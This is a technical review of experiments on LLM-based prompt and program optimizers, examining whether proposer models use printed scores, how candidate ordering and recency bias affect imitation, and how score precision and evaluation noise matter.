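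Another result suggests that the parent's code alone can matter a lot. When the researchers added the fixed-threshold program to the starting pool, the average rose from 0.327 to 0.529, a larger gain than from replacing independent prompting with evolution. The program itself scores close to zero, but its code contains the relation between signal quality and speed, which the task description leaves out. A proposer that receives the program as a parent can copy that relation into a better one.

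Deleting only the fitness value from the evolutionary prompts would hide little from the model in this task. The task description states the objective, and the diagnostics supply most of the quantities in it, so the model could roughly work out the score.

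## Does the model respond to the score values or only to the examples?

### Making the scores false

Deleting the scores tests how much they add to a search. A test of whether the model acts on their values replaces them with false ones and keeps the candidates and their order fixed. A model that follows the scores should do badly when the best candidates have the lowest scores. The table shows four versions for the arithmetic instructions from the first section.

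| Candidate | True | Inverted | Random | Absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Be careful. | 62.50 | 73.00 | 71.75 | |
| Write out each calculation first. | 74.25 | 61.25 | 62.50 | |
| Answer the question. | 61.25 | 74.25 | 74.25 | |
| Think step by step. | 71.75 | 63.75 | 61.25 | |

The inverted column shows 135.50 minus each score. Because 135.50 is the sum of the highest and lowest scores, the best and worst instructions swap scores. The random column shows the real scores assigned to instructions at random. The list has to stay unsorted, because sorting it from worst to best would reveal the true ranking regardless of the numbers shown.

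If the model responds only to the examples, prompts with true, random, inverted and no scores should all lead to equally good new candidates. If it follows the scores, true scores should lead to the best candidates and inverted scores to the worst, with random and absent scores in between. Comparing true with inverted scores is the most sensitive test, because inverted scores mislead the model as well as depriving it of useful information.

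### Search runs with false scores

In their main test, Kwon and colleagues ran all four versions with Qwen-3.5-9B on ScienceWorld and on two sets of short Python problems, HumanEval+ and MBPP+. They also ran a baseline in which the model saw no earlier attempts.

Showing the model earlier attempts improved the results on all three sets, and false scores reduced the improvement only slightly. On the programming problems, inverted scores gave slightly worse results than true scores but much better results than the baseline. Random scores did as well as true ones, within the variation between seeds. This held in ScienceWorld even though the prompt included an instruction to imitate attempts with higher returns.

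Kwon and colleagues also ran paired tests on the final results, averaging the three seeds for each task. With true scores, the share of unit tests passed was 0.037 higher on HumanEval+ and 0.014 higher on MBPP+ than with no scores. In ScienceWorld, where final scores span about 80 points, the difference was 1.96 points. The differences between true and random scores were similarly small. All six 95% confidence intervals include zero, but some are wide. For true scores against none on HumanEval+, the interval runs from −0.056 to +0.130, so true scores could have lowered the pass rate by about 6 percentage points or raised it by 13. They report no such test of true against inverted scores, the comparison most likely to reveal an effect.

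The effect may also depend on whether the prompt gives the score as a number or in words. In another ScienceWorld run, the researchers replaced the numbers with "failure", "partial failure", "partial success" and "success". With true feedback, the words worked about as well as the numbers. Inverting the words made the model do worse, whereas inverting the numbers had made no visible difference.

### The count of 14 in 360

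In these runs, each condition builds up its own attempts, so the candidates in the prompts soon differ. Kwon and colleagues therefore added a test with a fixed memory, in which they drew five attempts for each problem and used the same five in every condition. They tested six models on 30 problems from each of the two programming sets, for a total of 360 model-problem pairs. Each result averages five new programs for each of three seeds.

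A pair counted as "reward-sensitive" if true scores beat the baseline, random scores and inverted scores. It counted as "reward-agnostic" if true scores beat the baseline but not both kinds of false score. The table combines the two programming sets.

| Model | No improvement | Reward-agnostic | Reward-sensitive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-4B-Instruct | 50 | 8 | 2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 50 | 8 | 2 |
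| Qwen-3.5-9B | 41 | 17 | 2 |
| GPT-5-nano | 23 | 35 | 2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 21 | 37 | 2 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 28 | 28 | 4 |
| Total | 213 | 133 | 14 |

Only 14 of the 360 pairs (3.9%) were reward-sensitive. But in 213 pairs, the attempts did not help even with true scores, so there was no improvement to attribute to the scores. The other 147 pairs are a more relevant base, and 14 of them (9.5%) were reward-sensitive.

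Even that figure is a poor measure of how often scores mattered, because the rule treats ties as evidence that they didn't. Suppose a model sometimes fails a problem without a memory but writes 15 perfect programs in each case when the scores are true, random or inverted. That model-problem pair counts as reward-agnostic, although a model that used the scores fully could not have done better.

Ties were probably common, because true scores came out on top in only 14 pairs, far fewer than chance alone should have produced. If neither the attempts nor the scores had any effect and no two results were equal, each of the four conditions would come out on top in a quarter of the pairs, so true scores would win about 90 of 360. Among the 147 pairs where true scores beat the baseline, they should also beat both kinds of false score at least a third of the time, or in at least 49 pairs.

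The small samples add noise. If a model solves a problem half the time and each program either passes or fails outright, the average of 15 programs has a standard error of about 13 percentage points, and the difference between two conditions has one of about 18. A real advantage of 5 points for true scores would often show up as a disadvantage. Under the same rule, half of Qwen-3.5-9B's improvements on MBPP+ counted as reward-sensitive in the runs with a growing memory, compared with one in eight with the fixed memory.

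### How strongly a score affects imitation

A more direct measurement asks whether a score changes the model's tendency to repeat an attempt. Kwon and colleagues gave Qwen-3.5-9B ten attempts at a problem and picked a target *x*, either the attempt with the lowest score or the one with the highest. They then calculated how probable the text of *x* was as the model's next answer, once with all ten attempts in the prompt and once with *x* left out:

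Δ = log P(*x* | all ten attempts) − log P(*x* | the other nine)

They averaged this leave-one-out difference over the tokens of *x*, the short pieces of text a language model produces one at a time. A positive value means showing the attempt makes the model more likely to write it again. They also sampled new programs and counted how many matched the target, ignoring superficial differences such as layout.

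| Prompt | Δ, worst attempt | Δ, best attempt | Repeats of worst | Repeats of best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problem only | | | 0.7% | 1.1% |
| Attempts without scores | 0.416 | 0.162 | 3.1% | 1.8% |
| Attempts with true scores | 0.360 | 0.173 | 2.5% | 3.0% |
| Target's score inverted | 0.474 | 0.145 | 3.0% | 1.6% |

Showing the worst attempt without a score raised its log-probability by 0.416 per token, which makes each token about 52% more likely on average. A true low score made this increase smaller, and a false high score made it larger. Random scores for all ten attempts gave an increase of 0.417, almost the same as no scores, as expected if the model responds to the values and random values carry no information.

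Kwon and colleagues call the score's influence small because it moved the value by at most 0.058, or 14% of the 0.416 measured without a score. That figure compares an inverted score with no score. Between a true score and an inverted one, the value rises from 0.360 to 0.474, a change of 0.114, or 27% of 0.416. Per-token differences also add up over a whole program. Over 100 tokens, a difference of 0.058 per token makes the exact text about 330 times more likely, though it may still be very unlikely.

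The model repeated the best attempt 3.0% of the time when it saw a true score and 1.6% when it saw an inverted one (an appendix gives 2.4% for the inverted score, which is still lower). The relative difference is large, but both rates are low. Showing the worst attempt with its true low score also did not cancel the effect of showing it. The model still repeated that attempt 2.5% of the time, compared with 0.7% when it saw only the problem.

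Showing the whole memory had a larger effect. It raised the share of new programs that matched one of the ten attempts from 16.3% to 34.3%. When the researchers set every score to zero, the share was still about 27%. Moving an attempt within the list also changed its repeat rate more than changing its score did.

### A similar result with labelled examples

Kwon and colleagues compare their findings to an older result about in-context learning. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) tested 12 language models on tasks such as deciding whether a review is positive. Each prompt normally contained 16 labeled examples, followed by a new case. Replacing the correct labels with random ones lowered accuracy and similar measures by only 0 to 5 points, with an average drop of 2.6 for classification and 1.7 for multiple-choice questions.

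Examples whose labels were always wrong still gave most of the benefit, though one model, GPT-J, did nearly 10% worse on classification. Other changes lowered performance more. Replacing the example texts with unrelated sentences lowered it by 3 to 16 points for several of the models. Replacing the possible labels with random English words lowered it by 5 to 16 points when the model had to generate the label itself. Min and colleagues conclude that examples help mainly by showing what the inputs look like, which labels exist and how to format an answer.

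If scores work like those labels, past attempts help because they show what a plausible answer looks like. Kwon and colleagues tested this on MBPP+ by mixing lines from two past programs, shuffling lines, or inserting a token that caused a syntax error. Qwen-3.5-9B scored between 0.242 and 0.251 with these damaged programs in its memory, compared with 0.245 with the originals and 0.122 with attempts at a different problem.

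This counts against the earlier suggestion that the model did well without scores because it could judge each program by reading it. A scrambled program is hard to judge that way, although it still shows the function's name, the kind of inputs it takes and parts of a possible method.

The evidence that relevant examples help is weaker in ScienceWorld. The average return was −43.0 with memories from a different task and −42.2 with the model's own accumulated attempts at the right task. It was higher, at −32.5, with attempts that the model had made at the right task without any memory. Accumulating attempts over a run therefore had no advantage over using a batch of independent ones.

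The comparison with labels is also limited. Models have already learned from training what a positive review is, so the examples only have to show which task to do. In an optimization loop, however, the score may be the only information the model has about what the evaluator rewards.

### Classification with right-or-wrong feedback

Removing feedback did much more harm in a test by Monea, Bosselut and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Are In-Context Bandit Reinforcement Learners*. A model has to name the category of a customer's question without ever seeing a list of the categories. There are 77 in the banking dataset Banking77 and 150 in the more general CLINC150. Each guess is followed by a sentence of feedback on whether it was right, and later prompts include earlier questions, guesses and feedback. Each run covers 10,000 questions, and the researchers measure accuracy on 500 other questions.

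They built the prompts in two ways. One includes all past guesses that fit. The other draws a new random sample for every question, including each past guess with 10% probability. The table shows the final accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B.

| Feedback | Banking77, all | Banking77, 10% | CLINC150, all | CLINC150, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the run | 15.6% | 17.2% | 9.2% | 24.6% |
| Absent | 3.4% | 30.8% | 5.6% | 38.8% |
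| Inverted | 9.8% | 28.2% | 9.8% | 44.8% |
| True | 18.4% | 45.8% | 17.0% | 58.2% |
| True, right guesses only | 64.8% | 66.0% | 83.6% | 81.4% |

Monea and colleagues write that absent or inverted feedback led to "negligible gains" with both methods. That matches the results for prompts with all past guesses, although true feedback brought little improvement there either. With the 10% draw, accuracy rose by about 14 points on each dataset without feedback and by 29 and 34 points with true feedback, so feedback accounts for a little over half of the gain.

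On CLINC150, the model also did better with inverted feedback (44.8%) than with none (38.8%). A model that followed the feedback should have done worse than with none, because it would have avoided its right answers and repeated its wrong ones. The result resembles Kwon and colleagues' finding that inverted scores do little harm.

The largest gains came from leaving wrong guesses out of the prompt. With the 10% draw, this added 20 points on Banking77 and 23 on CLINC150 over showing every guess with true feedback. But this selects which examples the model sees, and every remaining guess carries the same feedback message. The message therefore can't help the model tell good guesses from bad, and showing only the right guesses with no feedback might have worked as well.

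The candidates could also differ between conditions, because each condition filled its memory with the model's own guesses. One right guess can lead to others over thousands of questions, so small effects have more time to grow than in Kwon and colleagues' 50 attempts at one programming problem. The feedback was also in words, which in ScienceWorld influenced the model more than numbers did.

### Setting every score to zero

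Song and colleagues tested a variant that printed zero after every attempt, and it did worse than their full method on all three tasks. But the zeros both hid which attempts were better and presented good attempts as failures, so either could explain the result. A cleaner comparison would have deleted the scores from the version whose prompt always asked for an improvement on earlier attempts. With true scores, that version worked about as well as the full method, but the researchers did not run it without scores.

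Both groups used ScienceWorld and reached opposite results, possibly because their prompts contained different information. Song and colleagues print a reward after each action. In their example, focusing on the water in a toilet earns 66 points, turning on the stove earns 2, and most other actions earn nothing. Kwon and colleagues' prompt describes its scores as cumulative returns for whole episodes. A total of 71 lets the model rank an attempt against others, but rewards for separate actions also show which actions to keep. Setting every reward to zero removes both kinds of information.

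Song and colleagues also tested whether scores affect processing inside a model, Qwen3-32B. They took five attempts at each of 100 creative writing tasks and gave each attempt a random score of 1 or 10. Then they measured the model's attention heads, the components that control how much each earlier piece of text affects the processing of later text. Attention to an attempt correlated with its score in 597 of the 2,048 heads they examined, compared with about 102 expected by chance. Attention was higher for high-scoring attempts in some of these heads, and higher for low-scoring attempts in somewhat more of them.

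The scores were random, so the quality of the attempts can't explain the correlations. The correlations could still be weak, since with 500 observations a correlation of about 0.09 is already statistically significant. They show that the numbers affect the model's processing, which agrees with Kwon and colleagues' leave-one-out results, but they don't show that the numbers lead to better answers.

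### Do scores help when the model lacks information?

Scores may help when they give the model information it can't work out for itself, which would explain much of the disagreement. Short Python problems resemble many that a model saw in training, so it can often produce a good answer after a few tries, and a pass rate adds little. In Banking77, the model can't know the exact category names in advance, and a score showing that a guess was right reveals one of them.

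Another test by Monea and colleagues supports this. They replaced the category names with arbitrary labels made of the word "label" and a number, so that the model's knowledge of language could not help. On CLINC150, Llama's accuracy rose from 0.8% to 27.6% when its memory contained only correct guesses and their feedback. Without the feedback, accuracy did not improve. Song and colleagues' test with hidden texts, where the score is the main guide to an unknown answer, also supports this.

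Kwon and colleagues expect the opposite in unfamiliar domains. They argue that the model mostly repeats what it already tends to produce, so scores can't easily steer it towards behaviour that conflicts with its training. Biology experiments can test this, because the effect of switching off a gene in a particular kind of cell is hard to predict from the gene's name.

In *LLMs for Bayesian Optimization in Scientific Domains*, Gupta, Hartford and Liu (2025) had language models choose 128 genes in each of five rounds to find those with a strong effect. After each round, the prompt showed the measured effects. In a control version, the researchers shuffled these effects among the genes. Across five datasets, Claude 3.5 Sonnet found an average of 53.1 effective genes with the true effects and 54.1 with the shuffled ones. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2-7B also did no better with the true effects.

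The results did contain useful information. On one of the datasets, a Gaussian process, a statistical method that updates its predictions after each result, found 147.8 effective genes on average, while Claude found 59.4 with true feedback. The Gaussian process did not always do best, but Gupta and colleagues found that classical methods usually beat the two small language models. So the scores must contain information that the model lacks, and the model must also be able to use it to make a better choice. A correct guess in Banking77 gives the model a category name to reuse, but finding an effective gene helps only if the model can infer which untested genes behave similarly.

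*Biology-in-the-loop* (Edwards, De Brouwer and colleagues, 2026) calls it an open question whether language models reliably adapt to experimental results, because recent studies conflict. Its system uses a language model for the first three of ten rounds, then switches to a separate network trained on 1,349 past gene experiments to use such results. In one round of one experiment, that network found 11 effective genes with the earlier results and 7 without them.

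*Does reflective LLM feedback survive a wet-lab-scale label budget?* (2026) tested a language model that adjusted a prediction method as new laboratory data arrived. Across 36 assays, repeated feedback had no detectable advantage over a single recommendation. Replacing a full diagnostic report with one number changed a correlation-based measure of ranking by only 0.0006. A later search found settings that raised the measure by 0.072, so there was room to improve.

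In program search, feedback can show more directly what to change next. Lin and colleagues showed the proposer several metrics and which program components had affected each one. In their ablation, both the extra metrics and the links to components improved results. On ten datasets, their system matched the final score of AdaEvolve, another program-search system, after a median of 31 of 100 rounds.

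### Limits for program search

Applying Kwon and colleagues' results to systems such as AlphaEvolve is risky because the setups differ in several ways. Kwon and colleagues tested open models with 4 to 9 billion parameters and mid-range commercial models, and they note that models above 100 billion parameters remain untested. In the fixed-memory test, stronger models gained more from seeing attempts but were hardly more sensitive to scores. This gives no sign that sensitivity to scores changes with model size, but noise in the test could easily have hidden such a trend.

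Their memories also held a random sample of attempts, whereas most program-search systems fill the prompt with high-scoring ones. In a smaller comparison, Kwon and colleagues found that a memory of the best attempts worked slightly better than a random one and better than a memory of the worst. Scores can therefore help when used to select which attempts to show, even where printing them does little. This is consistent with *ShinkaEvolve*, where selecting parents by score had an advantage.

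Filtering out weaker candidates could make the printed scores more or less useful. The remaining scores lie close together, so they distinguish the candidates less. But they may reflect differences that the proposer can't see in the code, such as which of two correct programs runs faster. Kwon and colleagues' programming tasks scored only the share of tests passed, and each run ended after 50 attempts, so a small effect had far less opportunity to accumulate than it would in a search over thousands of candidates.

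## Does the order of the candidates matter more than their scores?

OPRO and EvoLLM print scores and also sort their candidates from worst to best. Sorting can influence the proposer by conveying the evaluator's ranking and by putting the best candidates at the end of the list, where a language model may be more likely to imitate them.

### How much a ranking conveys

The four arithmetic instructions from the first section can be arranged in 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 orders. If all 24 seem equally likely at first, learning the right one provides log₂ 24 ≈ 4.6 bits of information, where one bit answers a yes-or-no question with equally likely answers. OPRO's list of 20 instructions has 20! ≈ 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible orders, so a strict ranking provides about 61 bits even without scores. Naming only the best of the 20 provides 4.3 bits, and FunSearch's ordered pair of programs provides one.

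The 61-bit figure is a maximum, because a proposer can often guess part of the ranking from the candidates' text. Some of the ranking is also noise, since candidates with similar scores could easily swap places if they were tested on other questions.

The proposer also has to know which end of the list holds the best candidates. If it knows only that the list is sorted, it lacks just one of the 61 bits, but it can't tell the best candidate from the worst. *Meta-Prompt Optimization for LLM-Based Sequential Decision Making* (2025) describes a model confusing the two ends in OPRO's prompts for route planning and line fitting. Lower values are better in both tasks, so OPRO lists solutions in descending order of value, with the best last. When the researchers asked a model to rephrase these task descriptions, it often took "descending" to mean that quality was falling. The mistake disappeared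 once they stated that the order referred to the values.

### Sorting in OPRO and EvoLLM

In the same setting as their score ablation, Yang and colleagues listed the instructions from worst to best, from best to worst, or in random order. Worst to best led to faster progress and higher final accuracy. They suggest that the instructions nearest the end of the meta-prompt influence the proposer most. This would be an example of *recency bias*, a tendency to write text similar to the end of the prompt, which Zhao and colleagues described in 2021.

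A list with printed scores contains almost the same information in any order, because the proposer can work out the ranking from the numbers except where rounding gives two instructions the same score. The advantage of worst-to-best order over its reverse must therefore come mainly from the candidates' positions in the list.

Besides recency bias, the proposer may be continuing a trend, writing something better than the last entry when the list improves line by line and something even worse when it declines. New instructions should then go further in the direction the list is moving, whereas recency bias should make them resemble the last few entries. The accuracy curves are consistent with both explanations.

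The curves also don't show whether order matters more than scores. A direct test would compare a shuffled list with scores to a sorted list without them. Yang and colleagues ran both versions, but in separate ablations that they report only as plots.

Lange and colleagues found that EvoLLM, which proposes lists of numbers, did substantially worse when they randomly ordered the generations and the candidates within them. They note that order should not matter in an ordinary evolution strategy, which treats the candidates in a generation as an unordered set. A language model, however, reads them in sequence. Hiding the objective values clearly hurt only GPT-4. Both tests were small, so the results are only suggestive.

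Shuffling may do harm partly because it removes information. Only the best candidate on each line of EvoLLM's prompt has a value beside it, so the order of the others is the only sign of how good they are. But shuffling whole lines keeps every printed value beside its candidate and only disrupts the progression from line to line.

Choosing generations and candidates at random, instead of taking the latest generations and the best candidates, made little difference as long as the prompt stayed sorted. This is easier to explain when the candidates are numbers, because even a random sample of past points shows which way to move if it is sorted from worst to best. A random sample of past text instructions shows no such direction, and the proposer may imitate the bad ones.

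### Moving one attempt to the end

Kwon and colleagues measured the effect of position on copying more directly. In the test that shows Qwen-3.5-9B ten scored attempts at a programming problem, they moved either the best or the worst attempt to the start or end of the list. Each attempt kept its true score. The table shows how often the model then wrote the same program again.

| Position of the moved attempt | Repeats of the best attempt | Repeats of the worst attempt | Repeats of any of the ten, when the best moves |
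|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 3.0% | 2.5% | 30.5% |
| First | 5.5% | 2.4% | 30.0% |
| Last | 13.2% | 3.2% | 41.9% |

Moving the best attempt to the end raised its repeat rate by 10.2 percentage points, while altering a score changed the rate by at most 1.4 points. The move also raised the total share of repeated programs by 11.4 points, so nearly all the extra repeats were copies of the moved attempt.

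Recency bias alone can't explain these results, because the worst attempt hardly gained from the same move. Its rise from 2.5% to 3.2% is within the sampling error for 500 programs per condition. The best attempt also gained a little from moving to the start of the list, which is the opposite of the effect expected from recency bias.

One possible explanation is that the model combines position with score. It may give the most weight to the last attempt, copying it if the score is high and avoiding it if the score is low. In that case, scores matter much more at the end of the list than the 1.4 points suggest, since that figure comes from attempts in their original positions. Kwon and colleagues did not move an attempt with a false score to the end, which would have tested this.

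The way they counted repeats could also contribute. If the model copies a failed program but fixes one faulty line, the result no longer matches the original. A failed attempt at the end of the list might therefore strongly influence the model without raising the repeat rate.

Copying the best program also doesn't advance the search, because an exact copy gives it nothing new to test. The experiment did not measure whether the programs that weren't copies got better. Yang and colleagues saw excessive copying when they lowered the proposer's sampling temperature, which makes its output less random. At temperatures of 0 and 0.5, OPRO often stayed on the same instruction for tens of rounds. Above the default of 1.0, the proposer more often ignored the earlier instructions, and progress became unsteady.

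In Kwon and colleagues' experiment, telling the model to try a meaningfully different direction had little effect on copying. The model repeated one of the ten attempts 30.0% of the time with the instruction and 30.5% without it.

### Promptbreeder's false heading

In preliminary experiments, Fernando and colleagues found that their model tended to write prompts similar to the ones late in the list. They therefore listed the prompts from worst to best, but to limit copying, they gave the list a false heading, "A List of Responses in descending order of score".

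With the arithmetic instructions, "Answer the question." would be number 1 and "Write out each calculation first." would be number 4. The heading implies that number 1 is the best. But according to the text after it, the best response is number 5, which the model has yet to write and which resembles number 4 more than number 1. This contradicts the heading, because the fifth entry in a descending list should be the worst.

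Fernando and colleagues write that they "lied" to the model because a truthful heading made new prompts too similar to the final entry. They report that the contradiction "appears to improve the diversity of sampling". They wanted suggestions that were good but still varied.

The trick sets the two effects of sorting against each other. The position of the good prompts makes the model more likely to imitate them, while the false heading reverses the ranking and so makes the model less likely to imitate them too closely. The trick can only work if position and the stated ranking both have some influence, because the heading would do nothing if the model ignored it, and the model would favour the worst prompts if it relied on the heading completely.

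Fernando and colleagues give no measurements for this comparison, so the size of the effect is unknown. Promptbreeder also removes near-duplicates before showing this list. That is another way to keep one style of prompt from dominating, and it doesn't require the prompt to contain anything false.

### Tests with newer models

Recent experiments show that order still affects language models, but they don't show that worst-to-best order helps them search. *Order Matters* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studied ordinary prompts in which a model sees several solved examples and then answers a new question. The examples have no scores, so their order doesn't convey a ranking. The researchers tested 14 open models and GPT-5 Nano, with ten sets of examples in ten orders each.

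Reordering the same examples produced an average standard deviation in accuracy of 1.97 percentage points, compared with 2.25 points for replacing the examples while keeping the order fixed. For GPT-5 Nano, order had the larger effect, at 2.34 points against 1.98. On GSM8K, where models write out a solution instead of choosing a category, the averages were 1.39 points for order and 2.20 for the choice of examples. Writing a new candidate is more like solving a GSM8K problem than choosing a category, so the choice of candidates may matter more than their order in an optimization loop.

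Li and colleagues also found that the order that worked best on GSM8K did no better than an average random order on MATH, a set of harder mathematics problems. This is only weak evidence against a general rule such as listing candidates from worst to best, because they defined each order as a rearrangement of an alphabetical list. There is little reason to expect an alphabetical pattern that works on one dataset to work on another.

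A test closer to an optimization loop found almost no effect of order. In *WordPolo*, McDonald and Emami (2026) had models find a secret word in up to 100 guesses. After each guess, the model receives a rank for how similar the guess is in meaning to the secret word, from 1 for the secret word itself to 317,756 for the least similar word. The prompt lists every past guess and its rank, normally starting with the most recent. The researchers compared this order with listing the guesses from best to worst, on 50 puzzles.

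| Model | Solved, most recent first | Solved, best first |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 42% | 42% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 16% | 18% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 6% | 8% |

A difference of two percentage points is one puzzle out of 50, so the two orders did about equally well. The printed ranks probably help explain this, since they give the model the full ranking in either order.

However, neither list ends with the best guess. The first ends with the model's opening guess, usually a broad word such as "animal", and the second ends with its worst guess. The experiment therefore doesn't test the arrangement that worked best in OPRO. Imitation is also less useful in this game than in prompt or program search, because a new instruction can keep most of a good one and change a few words, while a repeated guess is wasted.

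### Other ways to arrange the history

Designers of later prompt optimizers have also tried criteria other than score. In *Unleashing the Potential of Large Language Models as Prompt Optimizers*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2024) compared three ways of choosing past prompts to show beside the current one: the most recent, the highest-scoring, and the most similar in meaning to the current prompt. They used four Big-Bench Hard tasks and showed each prompt together with its performance. The table gives the average results for three pairs of models. The first model in each pair writes prompts, and the second answers the questions.

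| Past prompts shown | GPT-3.5 for Llama-2-7b | GPT-4 for Llama-2-7b | GPT-4 for GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.07 | 40.32 | 64.76 |
| Most recent | 41.93 | 42.02 | 65.26 |
| Highest-scoring | 41.84 | 41.73 | 65.26 |
| Most similar | 42.53 | 42.89 | 65.87 |

Similar prompts did best with all three pairs, while high-scoring prompts did no better than recent ones. The differences are less than 1.2 points, but they are all in the same direction. Tang and colleagues suggest that a model learns more from related prompts and may have difficulty using recency or importance.

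The finished optimizer, GPO, sorts the chosen prompts by their similarity to the current prompt, with the most similar last. The current prompt is the best one from the previous round, so this order should encourage the proposer to stay near a successful prompt without showing it how the prompts rank by score. However, the comparison in the table changes which prompts appear, so it can't show how much the sorting adds.

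*MALLM-GAN* (Ling, Jiang and Kim, 2024) kept the best-last order. The system uses GPT-4o to improve a prompt for generating synthetic data, such as artificial patient records. The score is the accuracy of a classifier that tries to tell real records from synthetic ones, so lower is better. Ling et al. put the better prompts last to help the model recognise what those prompts have in common.

The classifier improves during the search, which makes old scores misleading. A prompt that fooled an early, weak classifier might score higher than one that nearly fooled a later, stronger one, so sorting by the original scores could produce the wrong ranking. Ling and colleagues therefore rescore all earlier prompts with the latest classifier before comparing them.

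### A test that separates rank from position

None of these experiments separates the effect of conveying a ranking from the effect of placing good candidates last. A test could do this with four versions of a prompt, all listing the same 20 candidates without scores. Two versions would print each candidate's rank beside it, such as "rank 3 of 20", and two would not. No version would tell the model how the list is ordered.

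| Order of the list | With printed ranks | Without printed ranks |
|---|---|---|
| Worst to best | Ranking and position | Position only |
| Shuffled for every request | Ranking only | Neither |

If sorting helps because it conveys the ranking, a shuffled list with printed ranks should work as well as a sorted one. If it helps because the model imitates the last entries, a sorted list should work better than a shuffled one even without printed ranks. The two effects may also reinforce each other. For example, the model might copy the last candidate only when it knows that candidate is good.

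The quality of the candidates should be hard to judge by reading them. Otherwise their text might reveal that the list runs from worse to better, and the version meant to test position alone would convey the ranking too. Short instructions like those in OPRO would suit this test better than programs with obvious mistakes.

For each version, the researchers would sample several hundred new candidates, record their scores, count the exact copies, and check which earlier candidates the rest resemble. A fifth version would list the earlier candidates from best to worst with printed ranks, to test whether the proposer follows the ranking when position favours the worst candidates. Repeating all five versions with printed scores would measure the effects of order and scores on the same scale.

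Full search runs would still be necessary because the best order for one request may not be best for a whole search. Placing the strongest candidate last could raise the average quality of the next batch, but if every batch stays close to the current best, the search may stop finding better approaches.

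## How much numerical detail should the model see?

A designer who shows scores also has to choose how many digits to print and whether to break the total into separate results. Few experiments vary only the number of digits, but more compare a single total with fuller feedback, which usually works better, though the most detailed version isn't always the best.

### Whole percentages or 20 buckets

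OPRO's ablation comes closest to directly testing score precision, because it included both whole percentages and scores grouped into 20 buckets. Yang and colleagues don't conclude from their curves which worked better, so their result supports showing some number but doesn't settle how precise it should be.

Buckets tend to hide more as the search progresses, because later gains tend to be smaller. In one GSM8K run, the best training accuracy rose from 57.1% to 59.8%, 64.0% and 67.0% over the first four steps, and reached 70.1% at step 29. Rounding each figure down to a multiple of five would give 55, 55, 60, 65 and 70, which hides only the first improvement. In another run, OPRO found an instruction with a training accuracy of 78.2% at step 6 and one with 80.2% at step 107. Once all 20 instructions in the meta-prompt have scores this close together, most of them would share a bucket, and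 only the sorted order would show which scored higher.

Precision can matter even less on the other task in the ablation, sports_understanding. Its scores come in steps of two points, so decimals would add nothing to whole percentages, and a five-point bucket merges only two or three neighbouring scores.

### How much of a score is noise?

An extra digit helps only if it reflects a real difference between candidates. If a candidate's true accuracy is *p* and the evaluator draws *n* questions at random, the standard error of the candidate's score is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). OPRO's GSM8K scores come from about 261 questions, so at 70% accuracy the standard error is √(0.7 × 0.3/261) ≈ 0.028, or 2.8 percentage points.

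Suppose two instructions have true accuracies of 70% and 71%, and the evaluator scores each on a separate random set of 261 questions. The difference between their scores has a standard error of about 4 points, so the better instruction scores higher only about 60% of the time.

Testing both instructions on the same questions reduces this noise. Questions that are easy enough for both to succeed, or hard enough for both to fail, affect both scores equally and cancel out in the comparison. The difference depends only on the questions where one instruction succeeds and the other fails. If these make up a share *d* of the *n* questions, the standard error of the difference is about √(*d*/*n*). The table applies this formula to the same two instructions.

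| Questions on which they disagree | Standard error of the difference | Chance that the better one scores higher |
|---|---|---|
| 42% | 4.0 points | 60% |
| 20% | 2.8 points | 64% |
| 10% | 2.0 points | 70% |
| 5% | 1.4 points | 77% |

In the first row, success with one instruction is unrelated to success with the other, so testing both on the same questions brings no benefit. Similar instructions probably disagree less often, but even when they disagree on only 5% of questions, a one-point gap favors the wrong instruction almost a quarter of the time.

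The printed scores aren't enough to determine which row applies. The difference between a 70 and a 71 could come from three questions answered correctly only with the second instruction, or from 37 answered correctly only with the first and 40 only with the second. Telling these cases apart requires results for individual questions.

OPRO scores instructions on the same 261 questions each time and sets the scoring model's temperature to 0, so scoring an instruction again should give nearly the same result. That result may not carry over to other questions, however, and a proposer that follows one-point differences may be adapting its instructions to quirks of those 261. Larger differences are more reliable. When Yang and colleagues added a validation set as large as the training set, validation accuracy rose and fell with training accuracy.

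*Where Should the Evaluation Budget Go in LLM-Driven Agent Scaffold Evolution?* (2026) studied a search that improves the program around a language-model agent when candidates share only some test items. The researchers scored the first ten candidates on all 300 items and each later one on 60, then compared ways of choosing the items and calculating a score. A raw average ordered the candidates about as well overall as a score that used a model to fill in missing results. But the ten candidates with the highest raw averages were substantially further below the true top ten than the ten with the highest model-assisted scores. The researchers conclude that candidates need shared items and comparable scores as well as accurate individual estimates.

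At 70% accuracy, a score from 60 items drawn at random from a set of 300 has a standard error of about 5 points relative to the score on all 300. If one solution scores 72 on one sample and another scores 70 on a different sample, the two scores look comparable in a prompt, but their order could easily reverse on the full set.

Some evaluators also give the same candidate different scores on different occasions. In *Let the Barbarians In*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) applied three open-source search systems to ten problems in computer systems research. One was to control congestion in a simulated network where data flows start at slightly random times. One of the systems, GEPA, fully tests a new program only if it beats its parent in a small trial. GEPA rejected 89% to 97% of proposals on this problem, and the researchers warn that noisy trials can lead it to reject good ones. They recommend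 scoring each candidate several times and using the median. Averaging also works, but it takes four independent evaluations to halve the standard error.

Rounding scores takes little computation and may limit what they reveal about the evaluator, but it doesn't remove noise and can exaggerate it. On 261 questions, 195 correct answers give 74.7% and 196 give 75.1%. Rounding down to a multiple of five turns these into 70 and 75, so one more correct answer looks like a five-point improvement. Showing the uncertainty beside the score, such as 75 ± 3, would avoid this.

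### Exact scores in mathematics

Many mathematical scores have no sampling noise, so even a late decimal can matter. Lin and colleagues tested several systems on packing 26 circles into a unit square, where the score is the sum of the radii. AdaEvolve averaged 2.619, their own system 2.617, and two others 2.522 and 2.322. Rounded to whole numbers, the first three scores would all be 3. Yet a valid packing that beats the best known sum by only 0.0001 is a new record.

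Digits beyond the evaluator's precision aren't useful. For example, if an evaluator for packing 26 circles allows overlaps of up to a millionth, each radius can grow by half a millionth. This adds 0.000013 to the score without improving the arrangement.

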